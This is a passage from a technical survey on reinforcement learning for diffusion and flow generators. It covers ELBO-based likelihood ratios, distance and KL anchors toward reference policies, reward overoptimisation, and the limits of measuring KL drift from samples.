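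McAllister and colleagues regard the extra factor as helpful because raising the surrogate both makes an action more likely and tightens the bound. This is a fair argument for actions with a positive advantage. When the advantage is negative, the objective lowers the surrogate, which can happen by loosening the bound instead of lowering the likelihood. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) call such updates "cheating" in *DiPOD*. They call the overall process double drift, in which the ELBO drifts away from the log-likelihood, and then the gradient of the ELBO drifts away from the true policy gradient.

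Their smallest test case is a language model that writes two tokens, each A or B, and fills in the left or the right one first with equal probability. The likelihood of the text AA is the ordinary average of its probabilities under the two orders. The exponential of the ELBO is their geometric mean, which is never larger. Suppose every choice starts at 50/50:

| Probabilities of AA | Left first | Right first | True likelihood | True ratio | ELBO ratio |
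|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the gap changes | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 |
| AA becomes more likely | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

In the last row, an output that training was supposed to suppress has become 1.7 times as likely, while the surrogate shows a 20% decrease.

Once a gap opens between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, training on an output with a negative advantage tends to widen it, because the ELBO's gradient weights the two orders equally, while the true gradient weights them by how much probability each supplies. In the last row, the left-first order supplies 94% of AA's probability. If the two choices within each order are equally likely, about 98% of the fall in the ELBO after a small gradient step comes from the other order, which supplies only 6%. For an output with a positive advantage, the same imbalance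 closes the gap.

Jiang and colleagues trained this model for 1,500 steps with exact gradients. The bound was tight at the start, but its gap from the likelihood grew substantially under FPO.

### A lower bound for good outputs and an upper bound for bad ones

Sandwiched Policy Gradient (SPG), a method for diffusion language models, removes the incentive to loosen the bound. It raises the ELBO of outputs with a positive advantage, and for the others it lowers an evidence upper bound (EUBO), which never falls below the true log-likelihood:

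$$\mathrm{EUBO}_\theta(y)=\frac1a\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_\theta(y,z)}{q(z\mid y)}\Big)^{a}\Big],\qquad a>1.$$

In the two-token model, an upper bound with $a=1.5$ doubles between the first and last rows of the table. Training to lower this bound would therefore penalise that change instead of rewarding it.

With both bounds in place, SPG maximises a lower bound on the true objective, but a step that raises this bound can still lower the objective. For example, if the bound rises from 3 to 4 while the true objective starts at 6, the objective may fall to 4. TRPO's improvement bound is exact at the old policy, so any step that raises it also raises the true objective. SPG's bound is exact at the old policy only if both gaps are zero.

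The gradients can also point in the wrong direction. In the last row of the table, the ELBO weights the two orders equally, while the upper bound puts about 98% of its weight on the first order and the true gradient puts 94% there. The errors of the two bounds don't cancel, because they apply to different outputs.

SPG must also approximate the upper bound, which involves the logarithm of an average over whole noising paths. According to Jiang and colleagues, its approximation treats each token position separately and relies on masking, so it doesn't carry over directly to image or robot models. Estimates from a few samples are biased because the logarithm is taken after averaging. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) notes that SPG masks text in blocks to stabilise the estimate. In the two-token experiment, SPG's gap was smaller than FPO's but still substantial.

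### Tightening the bound during training

Jiang and colleagues call a gradient estimator adequate if it equals the true policy gradient for each output whenever the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. FPO and SPG are both adequate in this sense. The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is never negative, so it is at a minimum wherever it is zero, and if it is smooth, its gradient is also zero there. Both methods can therefore start well from a pretrained model and go wrong later in training.

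DiPOD keeps returning the model to the region where the bound is tight. It freezes a copy of the current policy, generates outputs from it, and trains the model to maximise the ELBO of those outputs. This is self-distillation, and it uses no reward. Suppose it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average ELBO, and the network is able to represent the frozen policy with no gap. Then, on the frozen policy's outputs,

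$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{frozen}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\mathbb{E}\,[D_\theta]\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ nats, self-distillation changes the policy by at most 0.07 in total variation, and at most 1% of outputs can have a gap above 1 nat. A later policy update of size $\eta$ changes the expected return $J$ by at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\big(\|\nabla J\|^2-c^2\bar\varepsilon\big),$$

where $c$ measures how sensitive the estimator is to the gap, and $\eta$ must be small. The theorem thus promises improvement until the gradient is about as small as the remaining error. The catch is that $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average gap on the distilled policy's own outputs, and self-distillation controls the gap only on the frozen policy's outputs.

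Running self-distillation to convergence before each update would be slow, so the practical algorithm adds the ELBO's gradient, scaled by a small factor (usually 0.05), to the ordinary update for every output in the batch. For unclipped FPO, this is the same as raising every advantage by that factor. With exact likelihoods, adding a constant to all advantages has no effect on average, because the log-likelihood's gradient averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. The ELBO's gradient averages to the negative of the gap's gradient, so on fresh samples the constant's only average effect is to shrink the gap.

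Jiang and colleagues tested this on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. The table gives percentage accuracy with answers of 256 tokens. GSM8K and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and in Countdown the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.50 | 36.60 | 12.50 | 6.88 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.24 | 37.00 | 75.39 | 25.78 |
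| SPG | 84.23 | 37.80 | 51.95 | 25.12 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.91 | 40.00 | 80.08 | 97.56 |

The large gains are less reliable than they look. At 128 tokens, adding DiPOD to SPG lowered Countdown accuracy from 68.80 to 44.53, and at 512 tokens from 70.30 to 55.47, so the average over the three lengths fell from 63.7 to 60.0. Sudoku accuracy also fell at both lengths. Accuracy is sensitive to the coefficient. On Countdown at 256 tokens, it was 55.47 with a coefficient of 0.03, 80.08 with 0.05 and 52.73 with 0.07. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and that Sudoku runs tend to settle near 25%, 40% or 100%.

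The SPG baseline also varies between papers. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports SPG at 70.7% on Countdown and 88.2% on Sudoku with the same model and answer length. Against those figures, DiPOD's lead would be about 9 points on each task. Evaluation settings differ between the papers, but the comparison suggests much of DiPOD's reported gain comes from SPG runs that did badly.

Jiang and colleagues tested continuous control on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid learning to imitate recorded human movements. The baseline was FPO++, a variant of FPO that applies PPO's clipping to positive advantages but pulls the ratio back toward 1 when the advantage is negative. They ran self-distillation once, before any reward training. It took 95.5 seconds in a run of about 4.2 hours, and rewards then rose faster on all six movements. This supports starting from a tight bound, but it doesn't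 test keeping the bound tight, because nothing tightened it again during training.

### Noise in the estimate

The problems described so far would occur even with exact ELBOs. In practice, training estimates each ELBO from a few random noisings, and exponentiating the estimated log-ratio biases the ratio upward by Jensen's inequality. If the estimated log-ratio has a normal error with standard deviation 0.5, the average ratio is 13% too high, and with a standard deviation of 1 it is 65% too high. FPO reuses the same noisings for both policies, which removes this bias only until the first update.

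McAllister and colleagues reply that the gradient still points in the right direction on average, and FPO with a single noising per action did outperform Gaussian PPO. Their argument is exact only while the ratio is 1. Once the ratio moves away from 1, its gradient is the ratio times the gradient of the ELBO estimate, and both factors depend on the same random draw.

PPO's clipping doesn't remove the worst of this noise. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1.2, the minimum in PPO's objective is the unclipped term. This makes sense if the likelihoods are exact, because a bad output has become more likely and the update should reverse that. But when the likelihoods are estimated, an unlucky draw can produce a ratio of 50 and multiply the gradient by 50 even though the policy has hardly changed. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) identifies this as the only case in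 which the objective is unbounded.

Even rounding errors can make training diverge. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), this happened in a few GRPO runs on ordinary language models because two passes through the same network gave slightly different probabilities. Gradient norms rose to between $10^2$ and $10^{11}$, and in one run the training reward fell from 0.59 to 0.01.

Noisy ELBO estimates can cause reward collapse in diffusion language models. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, trace the collapse to a loop in which noisy likelihood ratios cause gradient spikes, which shift the policy and make later ratios noisier. Their method clips every ratio, whatever the sign of the advantage, and normalises the ratios so that a single outlier cannot dominate an update.

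Another approach is to lower the variance of the estimate. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that its method does this if the estimated ELBO changes by a bounded amount in each round. It justifies this assumption by citing clipping and KL regularisation, but clipping in ELBO-based training acts on ratios computed from those same estimates, so the argument is partly circular.

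### ELBO ratios that work for images

Early attempts to use ELBO ratios for image generation did much worse than methods that add noise to the sampler. *V-GRPO* (2026) attributes this mainly to variance. The denoising error depends strongly on the noise level, so two images scored at different levels get different surrogate values for reasons unrelated to the policy.

V-GRPO makes three changes:

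- All images for a prompt share the same pairs of noise level and noise.
- The noise levels come from equal intervals, one from each, so every image is scored across the whole range.
- The squared error in predicting the clean image is divided by the average absolute error, which evens out the scale across noise levels.

Together, these changes reduced the relative spread of the surrogate within a group from 0.170 to 0.038. On FLUX, training became unstable without either of the first two. Training failed to converge with two noisings per image, four were enough, and eight added little. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5), no single change was essential.

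V-GRPO also limits each update, and ratio clipping was enough in most settings. An alternative trust region penalizes the squared difference between the current and old networks' predictions, which also helped preserve earlier skills. In a final training stage that rewarded only text rendering, the GenEval score fell from 0.92 to 0.87 with clipping but only to 0.91 with the penalty. When training makes one update per batch, neither limit has any effect, so V-GRPO compresses extreme advantages instead.

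The table shows results on FLUX after 300 iterations. V-GRPO reached MixGRPO's average reward in half as many.

| Measure | Untrained FLUX | MixGRPO | V-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.313 | 0.367 | 0.372 |
| PickScore | 0.227 | 0.237 | 0.241 |
| ImageReward | 1.088 | 1.629 | 1.731 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.370 | 3.418 | 3.437 |

V-GRPO trained on all four of these measures, so the table provides little evidence about overoptimisation. The SD3.5 experiment is more informative because it includes two measures that were not training rewards. ImageReward rose from 0.85 for the untrained model with its usual sampling settings to 1.52, and UnifiedReward rose from 3.03 to 3.43. V-GRPO had similar scores overall to DiffusionNFT, a method that avoids likelihoods, but needed 580 updates rather than about 1,700.

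### Do the two findings conflict?

V-GRPO and DiPOD correct different errors. Sharing noise between images makes the ELBO estimate more precise, but it cannot bring the ELBO closer to the log-likelihood. In the two-token model, the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood grew even though there was no sampling noise. A tight bound is still of little use if its estimates are too noisy to compare outputs.

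The settings also differ. V-GRPO starts from extensively pretrained generators, for which the bound is probably fairly tight, and makes a few hundred small updates. Its penalty on predictions also limits changes to the denoiser, which should slow the growth of the gap between the bound and the likelihood. A diffusion language model, by contrast, predicts several tokens at once, and its predictions under different filling orders can easily become inconsistent.

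Good rewards on images therefore don't show that clipping has bounded the likelihood ratio. V-GRPO's third change, dividing by the average error, makes this harder to judge because the surrogate then grows roughly in proportion to the error instead of its square. The surrogate is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and a clipping range of 0.03 doesn't correspond to any fixed number of nats. The clip limits the change in how well the network denoises the images in the batch.

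For an ODE flow, developers could measure how much the gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood has changed by comparing the changes in both on a few outputs.

### Diffusion language models and their decoders

Another mismatch arises in language models because the ELBO averages over random maskings of the text, while the decoders people use fill in confident tokens first, often block by block. Tang and colleagues point out that these decoders therefore sample from a different distribution than the one whose likelihood the ELBO bounds. Even if the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood were zero, the ELBO ratio would not be exact for these decoders.

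Applying the ELBO token by token creates a further problem, because the ELBO bounds the log-likelihood of the whole text and its individual terms are not token likelihoods. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that a separate ratio for each token became unstable and training collapsed, whereas training with a single ratio for the whole answer was stable. The stable version, ESPO, divides the log-ratio by the answer's length. With an upper clipping limit of 1.2 on the resulting ratio, a 256-token answer could become about $e^{47}$ times as likely, as measured by the ELBO, before clipping acted. Averaging over pixels in image generators loosens the limit in the same way.

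Guided Denoiser Self-Distillation (GDSD), by Tang and colleagues, drops the ratio. It masks part of a sampled answer and computes the probability the network assigns to the missing tokens. It then trains the network so that the logarithm of this probability rises or falls in proportion to the answer's advantage. A second term penalises squared differences between the network's log-probabilities and those of a frozen reference model.

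On Dream-7B, another diffusion language model, average Sudoku accuracy was 71.8% with ESPO, 81.3% with GDSD and 91.4% with a version of GDSD that also centres the network's scores. Countdown accuracy was 66.8%, 67.5% and 83.5%, respectively. On LLaDA-8B, GDSD without centring gained 3.4 points on Sudoku and 2.1 on Countdown, and centring lowered accuracy on several tasks.

GDSD avoids the errors that come from comparing two ELBOs, but its reference term doesn't bound the KL divergence between distributions over finished answers. The term compares predictions on randomly masked answers, and a decoder that fills in confident tokens first can reach partly finished texts that random masking rarely produces. The term also treats the masked tokens as independent given the visible ones, so it measures changes in the denoiser's predictions, not in the probability of the text the decoder writes.

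## What does a distance penalty toward the reference limit?

The simplest anchor for a generator without a usable likelihood is the squared difference between the outputs of the trained network and the reference network. It limits how far outputs move, whereas a KL anchor limits how much more probable they become, so a change that is large under one can be small under the other.

### Giving both networks the same noise

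Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, use such an anchor for offline RL, where a robot policy learns from a fixed dataset without further trials. Three networks train side by side:

1. A many-step flow, $g_{\text{ref}}(s,z)$, learns to imitate the dataset's actions in state $s$. No reward enters its training.
2. A critic, $Q(s,a)$, learns to estimate the total future reward after action $a$.
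3. A one-step policy, $g_\theta(s,z)$, learns to minimise $-Q\big(s,g_\theta(s,z)\big)+\alpha\,\|g_\theta(s,z)-g_{\text{ref}}(s,z)\|^2$, with the same noise $z$ going into both generators.

The robot uses only the one-step policy. This avoids sending the critic's gradient back through all the steps of the flow, which is slow and often unstable.

Write $D$ for the average squared difference between the two outputs. Then

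$$W_2^2(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ D=\mathbb{E}_z\|g_\theta(z)-g_{\text{ref}}(z)\|^2 .$$

This holds because pairing outputs that come from the same noise is one possible pairing, and $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance over all pairings. As described earlier, a limit on $D$ therefore also limits the smoothed KL to at most $D/(2\sigma^2)$. But $D$ can be large even when the two distributions are identical, so the penalty also discourages changing which noise produces which output, even if the distribution of outputs stays the same.

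A limit on $D$ gives a counterpart to the event bound for KL. Let $A$ be a set of unwanted outputs and $A_r$ the set of all outputs within distance $r$ of it. If the policy's output falls in $A$, then either the reference's output from the same noise falls in $A_r$ or the two outputs are more than $r$ apart. By Markov's inequality, the second case has probability at most $D/r^2$, so

$$\pi_\theta(A)\ \le\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(A_r)+\frac{D}{r^2}.$$

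With $D=0.01$, the policy has at most a 1% probability of taking an action at least 1 unit from anything the reference does. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require $D=0.000001$.

Park and colleagues report strong results for their distance-anchored method on 73 simulated control tasks. It often performs much better than methods with Gaussian or diffusion policies when the data contain several distinct ways to act. These results are evidence that a distance anchor works in practice, but not that it works better than KL, because the competing methods differ in much more than their anchors.

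### When the penalty compares velocities

Every update in Flow Q-Learning runs the reference flow to the end. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the flow only once per update. It also uses a critic that needs less compute, and with both changes training takes at most a fifth of the time of earlier methods that predict the whole distribution of returns. But with a single evaluation, training never computes the reference's finished action, so the bound above does not apply directly.

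Penalties on velocities need a longer argument. Start both flows from the same noise, and let $d_t$ be the distance between their states at time $t$. Suppose the reference's velocity is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that at two nearby states it differs by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Let $e_t=\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|$ be the difference between the networks at the policy's current state. The distance then grows at a rate of at most $Ld_t+e_t$, which gives

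$$d_1\ \le\ \int_0^1 e^{L(1-t)}\,e_t\,dt .$$

An early difference counts for more because the flow has longer to amplify it. Squaring, applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and averaging over the noise yields

$$W_2^2\ \le\ \frac{e^{2L}-1}{2L}\;\mathbb{E}\!\int_0^1\!\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2dt\ \le\ e^{2L}\;\mathbb{E}\!\int_0^1\!\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2dt .$$

The table shows what this means when the average squared velocity difference is 0.0001.

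| $L$ | Factor $e^{2L}$ | Resulting limit on $W_2$ | Sharper factor | Resulting limit on $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.027 | 3.2 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 1.48 | 2,203 | 0.47 |

Raising $L$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the simple bound on $W_2^2$ by nearly 3,000. If we know only $L$, we cannot improve the sharper factor, because a flow that stretches space at the constant rate $L$ attains it.

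Real flows may amplify differences less than their Lipschitz constant suggests. If all the training data sit at one point $m$, the correct velocity is $(m-x)/(1-t)$. Its Lipschitz constant goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1, yet every path converges on $m$. The proof also works if we replace $L$ with the fastest rate at which the flow drives neighbouring states apart, which is negative here because the flow pulls them together. But with two clusters of data, the flow has to send some neighbouring states to different clusters, and a tiny change in velocity near where they split can produce a different picture.

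A one-step generator avoids the exponential factor. Its output is the starting noise minus the predicted average velocity over the whole interval, so the squared difference between two such velocities equals the squared difference between the outputs. The transition-state generator of Li and colleagues has this form. A velocity penalty on it is equivalent to an output penalty if the penalty compares the networks at the starting noise and over the full interval.

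Lin and colleagues' penalty is further from that ideal. Their image generator makes four jumps, between noise levels 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The penalty compares average velocities over randomly drawn intervals, and half of these have length zero, which the sampler never uses. It also compares them at finished images with fresh noise added, which need not resemble the states the sampler passes through.

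### The update that a squared distance leads to

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient*, use a squared distance to limit each update. In every state, their ideal new policy maximises the critic's average score minus $W_2^2(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})/(2\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. They prove that a sufficiently flexible generator can solve this separately for each noise draw:

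$$g_{\text{new}}(s,z)=\arg\max_a\Big\{Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|a-g_{\text{old}}(s,z)\|^2\Big\}.$$

For small $\eta$, each action moves by about $\eta\,\nabla_aQ$, in the direction that increases the critic's score fastest. The update uses no densities, so it suits implicit generators. *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (Pfau, Davies and colleagues, 2025) is also based on Wasserstein geometry, but its update contains the gradient of the policy's log-density.

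To encourage varied actions, the proximal method adds Gaussian noise with variance $2\tau\eta$ when the policy acts, where $\tau$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. The deployed policy then has a density even if the generator's outputs lie on a thin set. Under suitable assumptions, the method converges linearly, meaning that the gap between its objective and the best achievable value shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round.

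This penalty is a trust region because its target is the previous policy. As with total variation, small steps can add up. Over 500 updates of at most 0.01 units each, the policy can move by up to 5 units.

By the same reasoning, when the anchor's target is a frozen reference, the ideal policy moves each reference output $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the point $y$ that maximises $r(y)-\lambda\|y-y_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, every failing output within $1/\sqrt\lambda$ of a passing one moves to the nearest passing output, and all other outputs stay where they are.

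Under a distance penalty, the nearest output that the reward model accepts may be one the reference would never make, such as a blurred picture that fools the reward model, whereas the tilted policy that a KL anchor aims for never produces anything that the reference could not. The distance penalty does cap the average movement $D$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, any policy that does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective has $D\le R/\lambda$.

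### What a small distance implies for the reward

Suppose the reward is $L_r$-Lipschitz, so that two outputs at distance $d$ have rewards that differ by at most $L_r d$. Pairing the outputs as before gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big|\ \le\ L_r\,W_1\ \le\ L_r\sqrt D .$$

With $L_r=2$ and $D=0.01$, the average reward can change by at most 0.2. If the proxy reward is Lipschitz, this bound limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the proxy. If true quality is Lipschitz, the bound limits how much quality can fall, regardless of the proxy reward.

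Unlike the corresponding KL result, this one doesn't require the reward to be bounded or light-tailed. Catastrophic Goodhart relied on giving a tiny probability to outputs with extreme rewards. If the reward is Lipschitz, those outputs are far from outputs with ordinary rewards, so raising the expected reward by $c$ requires a $W_1$ of at least $c/L_r$, however extreme the rewards are.

The premise is doubtful for neural reward models. A network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant over a bounded range of images, but that constant may be enormous. Changes too small to see can make an image classifier give a different answer. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned from CLIP, a similar kind of network, so they probably share this weakness, although the classifier results are only indirect evidence.

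In their video experiments, Lin and colleagues found that storing the weights of the reward model HPSv3 at lower numerical precision changed its score by only about 0.003 but substantially changed the direction of its gradient. This change was to the network rather than the image, so it doesn't measure $L_r$, but it does suggest that following the gradient over short distances is an unreliable way to find better pictures.

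A tight budget would not solve this, because useful changes require large distances. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Repainting an object of 100 by 100 pixels, with an average change of 0.3 per number, moves the image by a distance of 52. The same distance allows every number to change by about 15 brightness levels out of 255, which is more than the 4 or 8 levels commonly used in attacks on classifiers.

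An exploit of this kind need not harm the user, who may see no difference. But it wastes training effort, and the rising score gives a false impression of progress.

In other settings, small movements change true quality a lot. RL lowered the average error of Li and colleagues' predicted transition states by only about a hundredth of an ångström, although the geometries may have moved further. On a separate set of 85 reactions between pairs of molecules, the share of attempts that led to the intended reaction rose from 28% to 50%. This sensitivity was helpful here, but it also means that a small distance from the reference doesn't guarantee a small change in chemistry.

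The penalty anchors the policy to the pre-trained model, and the gains don't look like exploitation of the reward. Forces and energy errors also decreased when measured with an independent, more accurate quantum-chemical method, and three different reward calculators led to similar improvements. It is hard to say how much the penalty contributed to preventing exploitation, since an accurate physical calculation leaves less to exploit than a learned preference model.

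### Changes that KL and distance price differently

The table compares three changes to a hypothetical generator that produces photographs 99% of the time and drawings 1% of the time. Each drawing is at a distance of 50 from the photograph it would replace.

| Change to the policy | KL from the reference | $W_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every output shifts by 0.05 onto a faint pattern that the reward model overrates | Infinite, if the reference cannot produce the pattern | 0.0025 |
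| Drawings rise from 1% to 50% | 1.6 nats | 1,225 |
| An unwanted picture, 50 away from all others, rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 nats | 25 |

A KL anchor blocks the exploit in the first row, the faint pattern, but permits the switch to drawings because the reference already makes them. A distance anchor permits the exploit and discourages the switch. If $\lambda$ makes the penalty for switching to drawings one unit of reward, the penalty for the faint pattern is two millionths of a unit. Penalising $W_1$ instead of $W_2^2$ reduces the ratio between the two penalties from 490,000 to 490, but the switch to drawings still has the larger penalty.

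For a pretrained image generator, this seems backwards. Developers use RL in large part to make the model's occasional good outputs more frequent, and a distance penalty discourages that more strongly the more different those outputs look. The last row favours the distance penalty, which is large for a rare, distant output that barely affects KL.

A distance penalty may be sensible for a robot arm. Shifting every joint by a hundredth of a degree is usually harmless, even if the KL is huge because the reference is nearly deterministic. But penalizing each action separately still has the weakness of any state-by-state limit, as in the earlier insulin example.

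### Choosing the distance

The surveyed literature treats the choice of distance as a modelling decision. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, point out that KL offers no such choice. They note that developers can use the distance to define closeness by the motion of a robot's joints, the length of the shortest route through a building, or the distance between learned features. They also list a badly chosen distance among the reasons optimal transport methods fail.

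Euclidean distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two images look. Changing every value in a 512 by 512 image by one brightness level is invisible, yet it produces the same distance as turning about four pixels from black to white. Moving an object slightly can produce a larger distance than blurring the whole picture.

Most image generators work in a compressed space, so it is convenient to apply the penalty there. If the decoder that turns compressed images into pixels is Lipschitz, a limit on distance in the compressed space also limits distance in pixels, to the original limit multiplied by the decoder's Lipschitz constant. But the compressed space was built for reconstructing images, and pairs of images that are equally far apart in it are not guaranteed to look equally different.

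A distance measured in learned features comes closer to human judgement, but it doesn't limit changes that those features don't capture. A developer could use the features from the last layer of the reward model. If the score is a linear function of those features, $L_r$ is the length of the weight vector, and the reward guarantee holds with a known constant. This penalty would limit real and spurious gains in the score equally, and it would allow any change that the reward model fails to detect.

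### Which policy is the target?

A penalty toward the last policy and a penalty toward the original one can have identical formulas, but only the second limits total drift.

| Method | Target of the squared difference | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Output of a flow trained only to imitate the data | Anchor |
| Lee and colleagues | One evaluation of such a flow | Anchor |
| Li and colleagues | Predictions of the pre-trained generator | Anchor |
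| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues | Output of the previous policy | Trust region |
| Lin and colleagues, regression term | Prediction of a moving average of recent policies | Trust region |
| Lin and colleagues, separate penalty | Velocity of the frozen model from before RL | Anchor |

The flow in *Flow Q-Learning* keeps training alongside the policy, so the policy's target can change. The flow still counts as an anchor because the reward never influences it.

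*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen and Yoo, 2025) trains one network both to score highly under the critic and to match the average velocities that the dataset implies. The second objective pulls the policy toward the data directly, without a separate reference network. On D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, this method outperformed an earlier one that used a many-step diffusion policy. Computing the true average velocity by integration would be too slow, so the loss uses an equivalent identity that involves the derivative of the average velocity. In the usual implementation, that derivative is computed from the network being trained, so part of the target changes with the policy.

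### Regression and reward in few-step image generators

Lin and colleagues show that several RL methods for diffusion models consist of the same two parts. Take a finished image $\hat x$, add noise, and let the network predict the clean image from the result. Call this prediction $x_\theta$. The gradient of each method's loss is then

$$2\Big(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big[\,W_{\text{reg}}\,(x_\theta-x_{\text{reg}})\;-\;W_{\text{rwd}}\,\omega\,(x_{\text{rwd}}-x_{\text{base}})\Big].$$

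The first part pulls the prediction toward a regression target $x_{\text{reg}}$, regardless of the reward. The second pushes it along the line from a baseline $x_{\text{base}}$ to a rewarded point $x_{\text{rwd}}$, or in the opposite direction if $\omega$ is negative.

In DiffusionNFT, the regression target and the baseline are both the old policy's prediction, $x_{\text{old}}$, the rewarded point is $\hat x$, and the two weights are equal. For a single image, the two parts balance at

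$$x_\theta=x_{\text{old}}+\omega\,(\hat x-x_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\omega$ can be as large as 10 with the settings used in the experiments. The regression therefore doesn't keep the prediction between the old one and the rewarded image; it can settle ten times as far away. A related method, DiffusionOPSD, follows the gradient of the reward and confines its constructed targets to within 10% of the length of the old prediction, viewed as a vector. The same multiplication by up to 10 can put the balance point a full length away.

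Training never gets that far in one round, since it takes a single optimiser step before refreshing the old policy. If the old policy were an exact copy of the current one, $x_\theta-x_{\text{old}}$ would be zero at that step and the regression would have no effect, just as clipping never acts with one update per batch. The regression has an effect only when the old policy is a moving average that lags behind the current one.

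All the runs also included the separate penalty toward the frozen original model, with a weight of 0.0001. If DiffusionNFT's predictions are off by 0.5 on average at noise level 0.5, the pull toward the recent policy is about 250 times as strong as the pull toward the original model for the same difference in velocity.

The table gives results for a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 400 iterations. The training reward is the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore, and excludes the other columns. AWM weights the ordinary denoising loss by the advantage, and ReFL follows the reward's gradient without regression. The prefixes MeanFlow and DMD refer to two ways of estimating the instantaneous velocity, which a few-step network doesn't output.

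| Method | Regression to recent policy | Training reward | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval2 | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 1.450 | 10.30 | 1.113 | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Few-step GRPO | No | 1.461 | 11.58 | 1.193 | 0.379 | 0.382 |
| MeanFlow AWM | No | 1.477 | 12.59 | 1.265 | 0.363 | 0.413 |
| DMD AWM | No | 1.498 | 13.10 | 1.272 | 0.353 | 0.424 |
| MeanFlow NFT | Yes | 1.509 | 13.23 | 1.385 | 0.407 | 0.461 |
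| DMD NFT | Yes | 1.519 | 13.49 | 1.343 | 0.412 | 0.448 |
| Few-step OPSD | Yes | 1.641 | 13.06 | 1.476 | 0.463 | 0.493 |
| ReFL | No | 1.623 | 13.24 | 1.469 | 0.452 | 0.546 |

In each pair of AWM and NFT runs, the run with regression did better on every measure, including those it was not trained on. Between OPSD and ReFL, regression made almost no difference, and only ReFL improved text accuracy. The methods also differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the regression term. For both OPSD and ReFL, HPSv3 and a separate aesthetic score peaked by iteration 100 and then declined while the training reward kept rising, an early sign of overoptimisation.

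The damage was much greater when the accuracy of rendered text was the only reward. These are the first saved checkpoints with an accuracy above 0.82.

| Method | Iteration | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0 | 0.498 | 12.86 | 1.233 | 0.363 |
| MeanFlow NFT | 100 | 0.850 | 10.64 | 0.887 | 0.306 |
| DMD NFT | 100 | 0.829 | 7.58 | 0.556 | 0.277 |
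| DMD AWM | 200 | 0.936 | 5.05 | 0.092 | 0.244 |

DMD AWM, the method without regression, lost the most quality, but the comparison is unfair to it. Its accuracy of 0.820 at iteration 100 just missed the threshold, so its row was measured after twice as much training and at a considerably higher reward. At a weight of 0.0001, the penalty toward the frozen model did not prevent a large loss of quality in any of the three runs.

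Regression toward a recent policy did not prevent drift in video generation either. DMD NFT raised the training reward the most, from 16.54 to 17.93, and had the lowest overall score of the seven methods on VBench, which none of them trained on. Its VBench score fell only slightly during RL, from 83.68 to 83.38, but its videos also had the least motion and matched their prompts less well than before.

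## Can drift from the reference be measured from samples?

A developer who trains with any of these substitutes still needs to know how far the policy ended up from the reference. An auditor who can sample from both models but cannot compute densities can sometimes prove that the policy has exceeded a KL limit, but needs further assumptions to prove that it has stayed within one.

### How much drift samples can prove

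To show a violation, the auditor needs to compute a high-confidence lower bound $B$ on the true KL divergence from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that $B$ can hardly ever be larger than the logarithm of the sample size.

Their theorem grants the auditor more than samples. For $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, it assumes complete knowledge of $p$, here the policy, and $N$ independent samples from $q$, the reference. The method must work for every pair of distributions, and $B$ may overshoot the true KL with probability at most $\delta$. Then for any pair and any $N\ge2$,

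$$B\le\ln N\quad\text{with probability at least }1-4\delta.$$

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for an auditor who has only samples from both distributions.

The proof mixes a little of the policy into the reference:

$$\tilde q=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)q+\frac1N\,p.$$

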